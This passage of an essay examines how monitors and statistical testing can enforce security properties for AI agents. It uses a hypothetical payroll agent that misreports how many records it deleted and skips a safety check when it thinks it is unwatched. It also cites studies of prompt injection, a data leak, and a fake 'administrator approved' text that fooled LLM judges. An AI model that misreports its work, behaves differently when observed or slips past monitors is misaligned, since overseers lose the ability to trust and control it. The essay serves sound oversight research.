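They also had nine language models judge the assistant's steps one at a time. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in three of them, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick in 17. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six published designs for controlling agents and found none that compares runs.

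For ordinary software, Clarkson and Schneider describe a way around the problem when the bad thing involves a fixed number of runs. An engineer can run two copies of a program side by side and treat them as one system. The requirement that the two runs never differ in what outsiders see is then a safety property of the combined system, which existing methods can verify. This is harder with an AI agent, because the same model may by chance act differently on the same input.

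### One log, four requirements

Suppose the payroll agent is removing expired records one morning, and a monitor checks each deletion:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent checks that the driver in record 118 hasn't come back to work. |
| 9:02 | The agent asks to delete record 118, and the manager approves. |
| 9:03 | The agent deletes record 118. |
| 9:04 | The agent tries to delete record 204, and the monitor blocks it. |
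| 9:10 | The agent reports that it has deleted two records. |

**"No deletion without approval"** is enforceable. The monitor keeps a list of approved record numbers and compares every delete command with it. At 9:04 it finds record 118 on the list but not 204. The monitor should add an approval only when it comes from the manager, not from the agent's output. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, similarly uses only real tool results and users' messages, never text the model generates. The monitor still can't detect whether the manager read the request before she approved it.

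A program can check afterward whether **the report matches the log**, and so detect that the report gives two deletions while the log contains one. If the report is a form with a field for the number of deletions, the program could even make the comparison before the report is sent. A sentence such as "everything went smoothly" would be hard to check this way. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), this kind of structural checking can't cover rules about the meaning of free text. A report can also match the log and still be false, as with the bank statement.

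**"The agent behaves alike whether or not it is observed"** can be checked only by comparing several runs. Suppose the company repeats the morning with the same records but gives the agent reason to think nobody is watching, and the agent skips the 9:00 check. No rule requires that check, so neither log contains a violation. Only the comparison suggests that the agent is more careful when someone is watching.

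The company would need many runs of each kind, because the agent might sometimes skip the check whether or not it seemed to be observed. If the agent made the check in 96 of 100 runs when it seemed to be observed and in 61 of 100 when it didn't, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The company has to record the "unobserved" runs too, so the two kinds of run differ only in whether the agent can tell it is being watched.

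It also has to decide which differences matter. When Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the scheduling leak, their first analysis seemed to find it, but the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their program had counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasing.

**"The agent pursues what the principal wants"** can't be checked without a specification, and nobody has written one. Record 118 had expired, the agent checked it, and the manager approved the deletion. But the company may be expecting a tax audit and might have preferred to keep the record a little longer. Neither a monitor nor any number of paired runs can detect such a preference, because no one has specified what to look for. Drift scores don't help, because they are measured against the stated goal.

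Doshi and colleagues point out that nobody can verify an abstract requirement until someone turns it into a precise specification. The company had not done this before the early December payment.

### What rules on tool calls achieve

Several research groups have built monitors of Schneider's kind for AI agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the program asks the user to confirm.

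The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also tracks which earlier messages and documents may have influenced an action. It can allow an email to an outsider that is based on a public document but block one that draws on both an untrusted document and a secret file. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and includes a proof that its checker follows the rules' formal meaning. Ray's monitor instead relies on a language model to judge whether an action is allowed.

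| Monitor | Test | Harm, without and with the monitor | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Household tasks | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard; 0% | 58.6%; 54.3% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Prompt injection | 14.1% of attacks succeeded; 0.9% | 83.7%; 62.5% |
| *LEANGUARD* | Customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls; none | No significant change |
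| Ray | Prompt injection | 4.7% of attacks succeeded; 0.4% | 25.4%; 18.0% |

The rows come from different tests and models, so they don't rank the monitors, but they do show that the drawbacks of protection vary a great deal. Ray's monitor blocked 78% of the agent's calls. It also changed what the agent did next, and a few attacks succeeded only when the monitor was on.

Enforcement can also make an agent more useful. In airline customer service, Palumbo and colleagues' monitor raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks can do this by preventing an agent from silently corrupting records and making the task impossible to finish.

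Fixed rules are also fast. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor typically took under a millisecond per decision in the customer service tests. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which uses a language model to judge critical operations, increased the time for a programming task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%.

A monitor that keeps a record of earlier actions can stop some harms that build up over many small steps, such as the payroll agent's forty salary advances in one morning. Pandey and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent could share a calendar bit by bit until it had shared more than the user had agreed to. The agent did so in 22 of 60 runs without a monitor, and in 20 of 60 when a monitor compared each action with the task. A monitor that kept a running total stopped the oversharing every time and blocked none of the harmless runs. The payroll company could similarly limit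 the total advances in a week.

The rules can be wrong, and a monitor will enforce them anyway. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules, it turned a guideline about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. Other rules missed real hazards, such as a kettle of wine on a stove.

The monitor may also miss what the agent is doing. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's information is accurate. These conditions are close to Schneider's assumptions, and they are hard to meet for coding agents because a single typed command can do almost anything. *Tether* (2026) therefore infers a command's meaning from its effects on the operating system. In tests on coding agents, it caught every violation in the runs whose actions it could model, with false alarms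 in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases.

### Guarantees or statistics

One conclusion is that security should cover only what a monitor can enforce, because enforcement doesn't depend on why an agent misbehaves. The monitor blocks the deletion of record 204 whether the agent has drifted, made a mistake or tried to deceive someone. The people responsible for safety or alignment would handle questions about the agent's aims, and they wouldn't have to claim the same certainty.

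*Agentproof* (2026) gives this position some support, because all 15 practical agent policies in its evaluation were safety properties. But people tend to write down the rules they know how to check, so the result may be weak evidence about the rules they left out.

More seriously, this boundary would exclude part of the triad. Noninterference is a confidentiality requirement, and a monitor that watches one run can't enforce it exactly. Schneider defined a security policy more broadly, as any requirement on the set of runs a system can produce, to avoid excluding what people already consider security policies. Someone who rejects evaluation invariance because no monitor can enforce it would have to reject noninterference too.

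Defenders of the boundary can reply that engineers enforce a stricter rule instead. A company could forbid outside emails once an agent has read the salary table, which would prevent the leak but also block some harmless messages. It could also require the payroll agent to check for returning drivers before every deletion, so that the agent could not skip the check when it thinks nobody is watching. But that requirement corrects only a difference in behavior that the company has already noticed, and the agent may be less careful in other ways when it thinks it is unwatched.

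Pandey and colleagues also mention the option of keeping the secret from the part of the system that writes the message. An assistant that sees only free and busy times can't reveal the reason for an appointment. It is harder to hide from an agent whether it is being tested, because the agent can guess from how the task looks.

The other conclusion is that a security property may rest on statistical evidence. *PACE* (2026), a system for restricting agents' tool calls, already treats noninterference this way, as a yardstick to measure against and not something it guarantees. The strength of such evidence depends on the number of runs. If an agent never fails in n independent runs, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is given by

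(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Pandey and colleagues found no scheduling leaks in 80 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a leak. A payroll agent that failed on 0.1% of payments would still make a mistake every two or three months at a company with 400 employees.

Statistical guarantees can also prevent an agent from doing any useful work. Ray calibrated 23 language models as judges, aiming to let through no more than 5% of forbidden actions. For every model, the calibration procedure produced a threshold that blocked everything. Less demanding limits allowed some useful work, but an attacker could undermine them. When Ray added a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

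The same weakness can appear without an attacker. The formula assumes that test runs resemble real use, but they don't if the agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. The company's estimate, however precise, would then describe only how the agent behaves when it thinks it is being checked.

Despite these problems, the second position is more consistent with how the field already uses the word "security", because it covers noninterference and average response times. But it requires a company that calls evaluation invariance a security property to state how many runs it compared, under what conditions and which differences it counted. The company also has to repeat the comparison when the developer replaces the model, because the old runs tested an agent it no longer uses.
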